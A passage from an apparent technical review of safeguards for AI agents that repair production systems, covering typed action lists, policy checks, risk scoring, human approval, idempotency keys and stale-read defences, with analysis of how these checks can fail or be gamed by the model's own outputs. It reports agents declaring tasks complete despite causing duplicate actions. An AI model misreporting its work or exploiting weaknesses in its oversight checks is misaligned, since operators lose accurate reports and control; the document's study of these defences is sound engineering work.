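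A fixed list of typed actions gives finer control. Instead of writing commands, the agent fills in a form that names one permitted action, its target and a few values, and a separate program turns the form into a command. In *ARBITER*, Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) built a repair system for Kubernetes with only four actions: add one copy of a service, raise its processor allowance by at most a tenth of a core, evict one pod from its machine, or return a service to its previous release. No action deletes a volume, so the agent could not make the mistake in the full-disk example, but it could not free any disk space either. Each action a team adds lets the agent repair more faults but also gives it another way to do damage.

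Policy rules then test the filled-in form against the target and its surroundings. Habibi and Leon-Garcia's system lets operators list services that no repair may touch and set the hours in which repairs may run. It refuses to add capacity beyond the quota for that part of the cluster, or to evict a pod if too few copies of the service would remain. To avoid treating only the symptom, it also rejects an agent's proposal to give more capacity to a slow page's own service if request traces show that the page is waiting for a service further down the chain.

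A dry run shows what a command would change without changing it. Kubernetes can put a request through its usual validation and then discard it, which catches misspelt names and invalid values. A dry run can also reveal that a command meant for one volume matches three. It does not show how other programs will react afterwards. A team needs a simulation to estimate that, and the simulation can be no more accurate than its model of the system.

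Limits on rate and scope reduce how far bad actions spread when some get through. Besides the cap on each action, Habibi and Leon-Garcia limit how many repairs can run at once. Such limits help when an agent repeats a mistake across a hundred services, but not when the first deletion destroys the only copy of the data.

Whatever the rules can't settle goes to a person. In ARBITER, a plan needs approval if the planner gives it a confidence score below a threshold, by default 0.85. When the planner is a language model, this check is deterministic but relies on the model's own rating of its plan, so an overconfident model would pass it.

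People may also approve too readily. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic mentioned approval fatigue when it introduced a mode with fewer prompts. Fixed rules can help by rejecting clearly forbidden actions and passing clearly safe ones, so people have fewer requests to read.

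Habibi and Leon-Garcia report good results for their checks, but they tested few bad inputs. The checks allowed 77 of 78 recorded proposals from language models and denied one, which asked for three extra copies of a service when the limit was one. They also stopped all 11 inputs designed to get past them. Those 11 were not a random sample of bad actions, and even if they had been, stopping all of them would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%. The checks can also allow an action that is within bounds but is the wrong repair.

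### How GuardedAct scores an action

Most of these checks pass or fail an action based on a fixed limit. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to calculate how risky each action is. Their system, GuardedAct, asks a language model for a ranked list of repairs from five types: restart a service, drain it (move its work elsewhere), shift traffic, limit the rate of requests, or roll back a configuration. It then simulates each repair on a simplified copy of the system, replaying the last five minutes of measurements and following the effects for 60 simulated seconds.

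The first result is a number for the blast radius:

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s|a)

The sum covers every service within three steps of the target in the map of which services call which. For each service s, w(s) is its share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s|a) is the fraction of the simulated minute during which action a leaves s degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest 1% of requests take more than 50% longer than before, or if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. Suppose a restart degrades a busy service (weight 0.8) for half the minute and a quieter one (weight 0.5) for a fifth of it. Then B = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

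GuardedAct combines this with a score for how easily an action of that type can be undone, called r, to get the rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions in the current incident. If RC is at least 0.6, the action runs automatically. Otherwise it goes to a person. Cai and colleagues set the values of r from 30 recovery records they had labelled by hand. Configuration rollback has the highest value, 0.90. Restart has the lowest, 0.10, presumably because it permanently erases what the service held in memory.

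Suppose Bmax is 1.0 and both a restart and a configuration rollback have a blast radius of 0.5. The restart has RC = 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and goes to a person. The rollback has RC = 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 and runs automatically. The table gives the largest blast radius, as a share of Bmax, at which each type of action still runs automatically. It includes a looser threshold of 0.3, which Cai and colleagues also tested.

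| Action | r | Largest B/Bmax that passes at 0.6 | Largest B/Bmax that passes at 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% | 78% |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% | 88% |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 57% | any |
| Limit request rate | 0.45 | 73% | any |
| Roll back configuration | 0.90 | any | any |

B cannot exceed Bmax, so RC cannot fall below r. For a configuration rollback, the lowest possible RC is 0.90, well above the threshold, so every configuration rollback runs automatically, even if the simulation predicts that it will degrade every service in reach. GuardedAct also labels each action as low, medium or high risk, but the label isn't part of the formula. A change that is easy to undo can still do harm before anyone undoes it. An old configuration might point a payment service at a database the company has since retired.

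The other weakness is that Bmax depends on the incident. The worst candidate always has B equal to Bmax, so its RC is r. If the model proposes only a restart with a blast radius of 1.2, that restart has an RC of 0.10 and goes to a person, however mild its effects. If the model adds a candidate with a blast radius of 3, Bmax rises, the restart's RC becomes 0.64, and the same restart may pass. The language model writes the list, so its proposals set the scale used to judge them. A fixed Bmax, taken from past incidents, would avoid this.

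In the full-disk example, GuardedAct would be safe because its list contains no deletions. If someone added deletion to the list, the score probably wouldn't help. No running service depends on the billing volume, so the simulation would find no damage, B would be 0, and RC would be 1 for any value of r.

### The results, and a conflict in them

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network with 30 pods. They injected five faults, including an overloaded processor, a memory leak and a bad rate limit, 100 times each. The model they used was roughly as capable as GPT-4, well behind current models. They compared GuardedAct with a model that executes its own repairs directly, a fixed runbook, and a model restricted to the five typed actions but with no simulation or threshold.

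| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Collateral damage | Mean time to recovery | Actions sent to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct execution | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Typed actions only | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

Collateral damage is the share of previously healthy services that were worse off after the repair. The typed list alone accounted for more than half of the total reduction, 11.4 of 20.4 percentage points. This is encouraging because a typed list is far easier to build than a simulation of the whole system.

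The remaining reduction depended on sending 35% of the actions to people, but the paper does not describe who they were or how they decided. The recovery times suggest that review took almost no time. Recovery took 52.6 seconds on average with typed actions alone, and the simulation added 8.2 seconds. GuardedAct's mean was 61.4 seconds, which leaves an average of 0.6 seconds per recovery for a person to be alerted, read the proposal and approve it. An engineer who has to wake up and open a laptop would take minutes, and many of these recoveries would miss the five-minute limit.

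The paper's tests of the threshold also seem to contradict each other. Cai and colleagues found that recovery fell by 14 to 20 points when they removed the threshold, which they explain by saying that risky actions then ran unchecked and caused further failures. They also tested thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9. At 0.3, where only 5% of actions still went to people, recovery was 94%, higher than at the default.

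Removing the threshold should have the same effect as setting it to 0.10 or lower, since no action has an RC below 0.10. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.10 releases only the last 5% of actions. If each trial involved one action and every released action failed, recovery would drop from 94% to 89%. But the removal test implies recovery of around 70%, which is lower than the 78% for typed actions with no simulation.

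The threshold code may do more than compare two numbers. For example, it may move on to the next candidate when one fails, or trigger the rollback after a failed repair, in which case removing it would disable those functions too. The two tests may also have used different settings. The paper offers no explanation, so the removal test is poor evidence for the value of the threshold.

The overall pattern of the threshold results is easier to believe. As the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate of harm fell from 12% to under 2%, recovery fell from 94% to 65%, and the share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80%. More caution would be expected to reduce both damage and quick recoveries. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper reports harm below 4% near the default threshold but 5.2% collateral damage in its main comparison, and it doesn't define harm separately.

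### When a check is wrong every time

A deterministic check applies its rule consistently, but the rule may be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the requests that their checks had blocked with a correct solution to each task. The cancellation check had blocked 161 requests, all correctly. The baggage check had blocked 42, but 40 of those were part of the correct solution. A rule this bad in a repair system would block good repairs and give engineers a reason to switch it off.

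Teams also have to decide what happens when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the request through, so that a bug in a check would not block legitimate work. This is reasonable for adding a copy of a service, but dangerous for deletions. For example, if the volume labels are in a database on the full disk, the lookup fails, the rule crashes, and the deletion goes ahead. When an action can't be undone, a crashed check should block it.

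Blocking an action when its check crashes does not help if the check runs normally but wrongly approves the action. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide from late morning until evening, US Eastern time. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a command run during routine maintenance had cut every connection in its backbone, the network between its data centres. The command was meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands to prevent such mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping this command. The nature of the bug remains unknown because Facebook declined to add anything when a reporter asked about the tool for *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* in Communications of the ACM.

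The system therefore depended on the tool's check. Johnny Young, a security specialist formerly of IBM, told Communications of the ACM it was alarming that the tool could be a single point of failure. Fred Cohen, another security specialist, told the magazine that all tools have bugs, which is why systems need redundancy.

A second piece of automation then made recovery harder. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew their own addresses from the internet. That is sensible when one location loses its connection, because traffic can go to another. But every location had lost its connection, so the withdrawal made working name servers unreachable. According to news reports, employees could not log in to internal tools, and engineers could not get into the buildings to repair the fault.

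Repeating a deterministic check does not protect against a bug in it. A language model that misses a dangerous command may flag it on a second run, but a faulty rule will pass the same command every time unless the facts it looks up change. This consistency also makes rules easier to test than models. Engineers can run a rule on every command from past incidents, plus some commands that it must reject, and repeat the tests whenever they edit the rule. Counting wrongly blocked requests, as Reddy and colleagues did, does not show which dangerous commands a rule misses. To find those, a team has to test the rule on commands that would do serious damage, with the tools that carry them out disconnected.

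## Executing a repair only once

A correct repair can still do harm if it runs twice. Suppose the agent in the full-disk example proposes adding 100 GB to the disk instead of deleting a volume, and the proposal passes every check. If two workers each carry it out, the disk grows by 200 GB. The company keeps paying for the extra space, because many storage systems can enlarge a disk but not shrink it. Repeating some other actions, such as issuing a customer's refund, would do more harm.

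One fault can start the same repair twice in several ways:

- Duplicate alerts: the monitoring system repeats its alert because the disk is still full, or sends a second one about a database that has slowed down for the same reason.
- Two workers: both take the alert from the queue at the same moment.
- A crash followed by a retry: a worker makes the change but crashes before recording it, and its replacement starts again from the beginning.
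- A lost acknowledgement: the storage system enlarges the disk, but the network drops the reply that confirms it (the acknowledgement), so the worker sends the request again.

The agent may not know about the second request, because many client libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to call a service, resend automatically after a timeout. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured the effect on four models working with simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. Among tasks hit by a fault, every required action happened exactly once in 72% of tasks without automatic resending and in 50% with it.

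### At most once, at least once, exactly once

Under at-most-once execution, the sender never repeats a request whose outcome is unknown, so the action happens once or not at all. Under at-least-once execution, the sender repeats the request until it receives an acknowledgement, so the action happens once or several times.

The better choice depends on the action. Restarting a web server twice takes only a few extra seconds, so at-least-once execution is fine. For a payment, it's safer to send the request once and, if no reply comes, ask a person to find out what happened. Some actions are idempotent, meaning that repeating them gives the same result. Setting a disk to 300 GB is idempotent, but adding 100 GB to it is not. Even an idempotent request can do harm if a copy arrives late. If an engineer has since raised the number of web servers from five to ten, a delayed copy of "set it to five"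 undoes the change.

Most repairs should take effect exactly once. A worker cannot ensure this just by reading the disk's size and repeating the request if it has not changed, because an unchanged size can mean several things. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) separates three cases, and the table shows how many times the action happens in each. The key in the first two rows is an identifier that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request.

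| Worker's next move | First request failed for good | First request is still on its way | First request worked, but the lookup is out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send again with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not send again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Until a delayed request runs, every lookup gives the same answer as it would if the request were never going to run, so the sender cannot tell the two cases apart. If the request will never run, the sender must eventually try again to get the work done. A sender that always gets the work done will therefore also retry when the request is only delayed. If the original request arrives after that retry, the action happens twice.

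The proof does not apply if the service guarantees a maximum delay, because the sender can wait that long before checking. In Li's experiments with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave exactly-once results in 99% of tasks. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour did so in only 84% of tasks, and the average task took 50 minutes.

Executing a request exactly once therefore requires the receiver to recognise duplicates. If every copy of a request has the same key and the receiver acts on each key only once, the sender can safely repeat the request until it gets a reply. With keys on every action and a small program to attach them, Li's agents reached 94% under the same variable delays and took a minute and a half per task. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key the first time or changed it on the retry.

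### From a claim to an idempotency key

A worker gets the sole right to act by claiming a row in the shared store. The claim must be atomic, meaning that no other operation can come in between. If workers first read the row and then wrote their names in it, two workers could both read "free" before either had written. Instead, each worker sends one command that sets the owner to itself only if the owner is empty. The database checks and sets the owner in a single step, so the first command succeeds and the second changes nothing because the row already has an owner.

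Two workers could each hold a valid claim and still repair the same disk, because the alerts about the full disk and the slow database have different numbers. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a repair system that locks what the repair will change, which may be one service, a group of services or, rarely, the whole cluster. Repairs to the same service run one at a time, while repairs to different services can run at the same time.

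Wide claims slow down other agents. In an experiment in *Atomix* (2026), an agent held one lock over the whole system while it waited for GPT-4o-mini to answer, which blocked every other agent for about 700 milliseconds. A model that reasons for minutes would block them for that long. Claiming after the agent has proposed a repair is therefore better than claiming before it starts to investigate. Several agents may then diagnose the same fault, but this wastes only computing time.

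The row also has to remain after the repair finishes. If the worker deletes it then, a duplicate alert that arrives a minute later can start the repair again. The worker should instead mark the row as done, and the system should create a new row only for a new incident.

A worker may crash while it holds a claim, so the claim needs a time limit. A lease is a claim that expires after a set time unless the worker renews it. Kleppmann (2016) points out in *How to do distributed locking* that a lease can also expire while a program is only paused, for instance for garbage collection (freeing unused memory). When it resumes, the worker may carry on as if it still held the claim, as in the full-disk example.

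Checking the lease again just before acting makes a worker less likely to act on an expired lease, but the worker can still pause between the check and the action. The target of the action therefore has to do some of the checking, which it can do with a fencing token, a number that rises with each new claim. The worker sends its token with every request, and the target refuses any request whose token is lower than the highest it has received.

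An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver carries out the request only once, even if it arrives several times. The receiver stores the key with the result, and if the key arrives again, it returns the stored result without repeating the action. The simulated billing service in Li's study, modelled on the payment company Stripe, also rejects a known key that arrives with different details, such as a new amount. Receivers eventually discard keys. In Liu and colleagues' test, the stated retention period is 24 hours, after which a retry with the old key may repeat the action.

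The worker should save the key in the claim row before it sends anything, so that whoever takes over can use the same one.

### What happens when a paused worker wakes

In the following timeline, worker A pauses at the worst moment, just after its last check of the claim row.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | A claims the disk with a 60-second lease and receives token 7. |
| 10:00:10 | A confirms that it holds the lease, writes "about to add 100 GB" and a key in the row, then pauses. |
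| 10:01:00 | A's lease expires. |
| 10:01:05 | B claims the disk, receives token 8 and finds A's key in the row. |
| 10:01:10 | B sends the request with token 8 and A's key. The disk grows by 100 GB. |
| 10:02:00 | A wakes and sends its own request with token 7 and the same key. |

The fencing token stops A, because the storage system has already accepted token 8. The idempotency key would also prevent a second enlargement, because the storage system has already carried out a request with that key. The claim doesn't stop A, because A has already passed that check. The lease doesn't stop A either, because its expiry only allowed B to start.

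The token and the key protect against different mistakes. Suppose A wakes at 10:01:07, after B has made its claim but before B has sent its request. The storage system has not received token 8 yet, so it accepts A's request with token 7. Three seconds later it accepts B's request with token 8, and only the shared key prevents the disk from growing twice.

Now suppose that B ignores A's entry and adds 50 GB under its own key. When A wakes at 10:02:00, the storage system has no record of A's key, so only the token stops A.

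Both mechanisms work only if the target supports them. If it does not, a control program in front of the target can check tokens and keys, provided every request goes through it. But the program cannot take back a request it has already passed on.

### A claim held by a dead worker

The opposite failure is that no worker repairs the fault. If a worker crashes while holding a claim without a time limit, the other workers will skip the job because it is still marked as taken. A claim that expires (a lease) limits the delay but does not remove it. Suppose a disk is 96% full and gains a percentage point every two minutes. If a worker crashes just after taking a ten-minute lease on the repair, the disk will be full two minutes before another worker can start.

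A shorter lease reduces this wait but expires more often on workers that are merely slow. Teams can reduce this trade-off by using short leases that the worker renews while it is working. However, a program may keep renewing the lease in the background after the repair itself has hung, so the repair also needs a limit on its total time. With fencing tokens and idempotency keys in place, a lease that expires too early mostly wastes work, so the team can use a shorter one.

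The shared store can also fail. If it keeps its data on the full disk, workers cannot write the claims they need before freeing space.

Whoever takes over a repair needs to know how far the first worker got. Bindschaedler's system keeps a journal of when each repair started, which actions it completed and how it ended. After a crash, the system reads the journal and either finishes the repair or reverses it. The aim is at-most-once execution. But if the crash came after the system sent a request and before it recorded the request's success, the journal alone cannot show whether the request succeeded. Suppose the interrupted action was to add two copies of a service. If the copies were never added and the system reverses the action by removing two, the service ends up two copies short.

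In the timeline, B can handle this because the row contains A's key. B sends the same request again with that key, and the storage system either carries it out or returns the earlier result. If the target doesn't accept keys, B has to check whether the change was already made, within the limits that Li proved, or ask a person.

### Requests that a language model writes afresh

Idempotency keys work only if the receiver can recognise a retry as a copy of the original request. An ordinary program can ensure this by saving the request and resending it, but a language model writes the request afresh and may change the key, the wording or the order of the details. The receiver may then treat the retry as a new request.

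*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent crashes and its software restores it to an earlier saved point. The agent, Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code, sent money through a simulated bank and gave each transfer a unique reference. After the restore it had no memory of the first transfer, so in all ten trials it created a new reference and paid again. It made no duplicate payments in ten trials without a restore. The paper also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that enforces that an agent's actions execute exactly once.

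Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents inevitably send different requests after a restore. Ten trials on one task with one model are weak evidence for "inevitably", but the mechanism is clear, since an agent asked for a unique reference should produce a new one. Li's results suggest that the main problem is that the agent loses its memory of the earlier request. When agents could still see that request and every service accepted keys, they reused the original key in 432 retries and changed it in only two, both of which led to duplicates. In another 56 retries, the first request had no key, and 68% led to duplicates.

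Models can also choose the wrong key when given two. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the original key and an invalid one after a timeout. Luna recovered safely with the original key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key a "candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the original every time. The test covered only four tasks, but it shows that a label's wording can determine whether a retry is safe.

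These results favour having ordinary code create the key and store it where a restore can't erase it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the approximate time. An identical retry within the same period gets the same key, but the key changes if the retry falls in the next period or if the model rewords a comment that counts as one of the details. A key built from the claim and the step number avoids both problems, because it contains neither the time nor anything the model wrote.

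The code still has to recognise whether a request is a retry or a new step. Zheng and colleagues propose a rule called replay-or-fork. The system logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log, ignoring details that normally change, such as reference numbers. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the system returns the recorded result without repeating the action (replay). If the meaning has changed, for example because the money would go to someone else, the system blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work (fork).

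Zheng and colleagues have not built this system, so its error rate is unknown. The comparison relies on a model, which they acknowledge can misclassify a request. If the model mistakes a retry for a new action, the worst result should be a delay while someone investigates. Mistaking a new action for a retry is harder to notice, because the agent receives an old result and continues as though a new repair had been made.

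### Recording what an approval has already paid for

Approvals can also lead to an action being repeated. Many systems give an agent a single-use token (unrelated to a fencing token) when a person approves an action. If the action runs but the acknowledgement is lost, the agent may ask again, receive a second token for the same approval, and repeat the action, even though each token is used only once.

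Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents request an action again when they can't tell whether it worked. They tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, leaving the outcome uncertain in one of four ways. Across 10,152 runs, the agents requested an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after lost acknowledgements, 46% after timeouts, 31% after ambiguous results and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. These figures count requests, which a later check could still stop.

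Their remedy is a durable ledger with one record for each combination of an action and a person's confirmation. Asking again returns the existing record. For an action approved once, the record moves through three states:

1. Issued: a person has approved the action, and no worker has started it.
2. Prepared: one worker has taken the right to carry it out. The ledger makes this change by compare-and-set, so only one worker can succeed, and it creates the idempotency key at the same moment.
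3. Committed: the target has returned a receipt with the same key.

If a worker crashes in the prepared state, its replacement continues with the existing key. The ledger allowed no duplicates in any of the 282 cases when eight workers tried to act at once, or when a worker retried after a crash. It also allowed none in 12,000 further tests that killed and restarted the process at different points. On average, the ledger's steps took less than a millisecond.

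Those results depend on a receiver that discards repeated keys. When Xu and colleagues ran a control with a receiver that does not, duplicate actions reappeared. The ledger still limited the number of approvals and workers, but it could not be used to determine whether an action had happened before its receipt went missing. Without the receiver's check, an action can happen twice even when the claim, the lease and the ledger all work correctly.

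The ledger also has to treat two differently worded requests as the same action when they are equivalent. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for each tool and tested them on 324 pairs of equivalent requests. The rules cut the share of pairs treated as different actions from 13.9% to 0.9%. They merged none of another 324 pairs whose requests were different. Writing such rules takes work for every tool, and the ledger doesn't check whether the approved action was a good idea.

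### Duplicate effects after a lost acknowledgement

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how much depends on the receiver. It tested agents on 12 simulated business tasks, including a database change, a wire transfer and the deployment of a new version of a service. Each trial had two runs, one without a fault and one in which the action succeeded but its acknowledgement was lost. The main study ran 2,880 trials with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. In trials where the fault-free run succeeded, they recovered from the lost acknowledgement without leaving a duplicate only 46.7% of the time.

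Sah and colleagues later repeated the test with two commercial models and then made all 12 services able to recognise keys. The table shows how often the faulted runs produced duplicates.

| Method | Models | Trials | Duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry without a key | Two Llama models | 960 | 53.3% |
| Retry with a key, which 3 of 12 services recognise | Two Llama models | 960 | 45.4% |
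| Retry without a key | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 480 | 65.6% |
| Retry without a key | GLM-5.2 | 480 | 51.3% |
| Retry with a key, which all 12 services recognise | Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 | 960 | 0% |

Sending keys helped little when most services ignored them. Duplicates disappeared on the three services that recognised keys. Three others were safe for different reasons, for example because a database rejected a repeat of the same structural change. The remaining six produced all 436 duplicates in the second row. With the commercial models, extending key recognition from three services to all 12 raised recovery from 33.2% to 97.2%.

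There were only 12 tasks, and repeating each one many times does not enlarge the sample of tasks. When only three services recognised the keys, the improvement in recovery was not statistically significant, either in the main study or with the commercial models. Every lost acknowledgement in the main study followed a successful action, so a worker that never retried would have caused no duplicates. If some requests had failed, the same worker would have left those repairs undone.

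The high duplicate rates also reflect the retry method, which resent a request after any error without checking whether the first had worked. In Li's study, agents could check before deciding whether to resend. The six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, produced duplicates in 0.5% of tasks after a lost acknowledgement. But when the first request was still on its way, they produced duplicates in 56% of tasks. Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%. When the network delivered one request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%, because the agents received a normal reply and had no reason to suspect a problem.

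Li's prompts also told the agents to perform every action exactly once. Across six of the models, removing that instruction raised duplicates from 58% to 71% when requests arrived late.

An extra safeguard made one strong model less careful. Li added a program described as checking for an existing result before any retry. The description was misleading because the program could not detect requests still on their way. With the program in place, GPT-6 Sol asked a person for help in 3% of the late-request cases, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Sagan's worry that people relax when others are on guard seems to apply to at least one model too.

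Keys on every service were far more effective, cutting duplicates across four models from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. Agents attached a key in 98% of the tasks without help.

Agents rarely noticed the duplicates they caused. In 90% of the 1,279 tasks with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported that the work was complete. A team has to count the changes at the target to find duplicates, because the agent's report will usually look normal.

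## Checking again immediately before acting

A worker can hold a valid claim, send the right key and still carry out a repair that is no longer needed. For example, an engineer might free enough disk space by hand while the agent is working out which volume to delete. The claim blocks other workers, but the engineer can free space and the billing job can attach its volume without one.

The first policy check uses the facts as they stood when the agent made its proposal, so it can't catch later changes. For example, a rule that allows the deletion of unattached volumes may correctly approve a deletion at 23:50, but that approval will be wrong at midnight if the volume has been attached since. Re-validation is meant to catch such changes.

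A program may check a fact, then act on the result after the fact has changed. Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use".

### Why agents widen the gap

A database transaction usually takes milliseconds. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's equivalent takes seconds to minutes, and most of that time goes on the language model's reasoning. Waiting for a person's approval can add hours. What the agent reads stays in its context, the text that the model works from, and the model treats it as current until something prompts it to look again. An agent that summarises its findings may also lose track of when it read each fact.

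Lyu and colleagues recorded an example on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty release had put the wrong software image on several services, and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later receive a small share of its traffic. B read the service's image at 4.5 seconds, when it was still the wrong one, and created the canary from it at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the services on a list it had made before the canary existed. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the wrong image. A saw the canary in its final check and judged it outside its task. The agents never changed the same object, so requiring each agent to claim the objects it changed would not have prevented this.

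Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested agents for this weakness on 66 tasks. Three defences used together, including a monitor for changes, cut the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents. The problem occurs because a web page can change after the agent plans a click but before it clicks.

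### Reading the facts again

The simplest remedy is to check the facts again just before acting, but this works poorly if the agent does the checking. Suppose the agent lists the volumes again, sees that the billing volume is still unattached, and takes ten seconds to reason about the result and write the delete command. If the billing job attaches the volume in those ten seconds, the agent deletes a volume in use even though the second check passed. Ordinary code that checks and then immediately deletes reduces the delay between the two steps to milliseconds, but the volume could still be attached in that time.

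Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much the remaining gap between the second read and the write matters. Their test system, ShiftGuard, runs 16 operations, such as restarting a job or deleting an unused file, on a PostgreSQL database. In one test, a second program changed the facts during this gap. The action became unsafe in 45.5% of trials, and the second read prevented none of these unsafe writes.

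In another test, the changes came at random times. Workers that did the second read made unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. Under one heavy load, workers that did not check at all made unsafe writes in 66% of attempts.

The 0.2% is probably too low for most repairs. The database ran locally, while a request to a cloud service takes longer and leaves a wider gap between the check and the action. Changes in real systems also aren't always random. If a clean-up agent and a billing job both start at midnight, they may collide every month.

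### Version numbers

Databases faced this problem long before agents did. One solution is to lock everything a transaction reads, so that nobody else can change it, but then others have to wait. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed letting transactions run without locks and looking for conflicts at the end. They called this optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare. A transaction has up to three phases:

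1. Read: the transaction reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies.
2. Validation: the system checks whether any transaction that finished in the meantime changed something this one had read. If so, the transaction starts again.
3. Write: the system makes the private copies public.

In the simplest version, only one transaction at a time can be in the validation and write phases, so nothing can change between the check and the write.

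Many modern systems make this check with a version number. Every Kubernetes object has a resource version that changes with each modification. According to the technical site support.tools, Kubernetes rejects an update if the version in the request differs from the stored one. But many commands, including an ordinary delete, include no version unless someone adds one, and Kubernetes then runs them even if the object has changed.

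The version should come from ordinary code, for the same reason as the idempotency key. When ShiftGuard used the version from the language model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different version from the one it had been given. If the model was given version 17 but wrote 18 by mistake, and the record has since moved to version 18, the check passes. When the software recorded the version itself, the same proposals led to no unsafe writes.

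A version check also blocks safe actions, because it treats every change as a conflict. Adding a note to a record changes its version just as revoking its "safe to delete" mark does. In the heaviest random-timing tests, with 0.3 seconds between reading and writing, the version check needlessly blocked between 4.8% and 45.5% of attempts, depending on how many of the changes were harmless. An agent that reasons for five minutes leaves far more time for such changes. The worker can avoid most of these blocks by reading the record again, checking that the facts that matter still hold, and sending the write with the version from that second read.

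### Putting the condition in the write

The strongest remedy is to include the required conditions in the command itself, as in "delete this volume if nothing is attached to it and it is not marked as protected". The storage system tests the conditions and deletes the volume in a single step, so the deletion fails if the billing job has attached the volume even a millisecond earlier.

If the deletion comes first, the billing job finds no volume and the data is lost. Checking again cannot prevent this, because the condition was true at the moment of deletion.

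The table compares the three remedies in the ShiftGuard test that placed every change in the worst possible spot. The last column covers five dangers that the team deliberately left out of the written conditions.

| Remedy | Harmful changes that led to unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Omitted dangers stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read again, then write | 100% | 0% | not reported |
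| Version number | 0% | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| Condition in the write | 0% | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The 80% mainly reflects the design of the test, in which four out of five harmless changes modified the record. Written conditions protect only against dangers that somebody thought of, as the last column shows. The version check stopped three of the five dangers that the conditions omitted, such as an expired approval, because they changed the record. It missed the other two, a new reference to an item awaiting deletion and an exhausted quota, because the database stored those facts in other tables.

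The new reference closely resembles the reattached volume, since Kubernetes records attachments in separate objects. Zheng, Long and colleagues tried three versions of this deletion, with 100 trials in each situation. A condition on the item's own record never detected the reference. A condition that also checked the reference table worked if the other program had already saved its reference, but if the program was still saving it when the deletion began, the deletion went ahead every time. Only the third version, which made both programs lock the item's record first, always worked, and it added about 0.2 milliseconds.

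The lock protects the billing volume only if every program that attaches volumes also uses the lock. If a team cannot change those programs, it can block new attachments to the volume, confirm that no attachments remain, and then delete the volume.

Version numbers and written conditions miss different things, so a system should check both before deleting data. A deletion blocked unnecessarily can be retried, but one that goes ahead after a missed change may destroy the only copy of the data. The same team wrote ShiftGuard's conditions and the program that judged the results, so conditions written for a real system will probably have more gaps.

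### After a refusal

In Kung and Robinson's scheme, a transaction that fails validation starts again. A database loses little work this way, but an agent may lose minutes of reasoning. Lyu and colleagues tried the scheme on ten workloads in which agents often got in each other's way. The agents restarted 0.95 times per trial on average, took longer than agents working one after another, and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Locking was only 4% faster than working in turn.

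CoAgent instead tells the agent what has changed and lets it redo only the affected steps. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents take turns, and the results were correct almost as often. But it relies on the agent to judge whether a change matters, and one inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, misjudged this in 5% of trials. For a destructive repair, a condition in the write itself should therefore determine whether it goes ahead.

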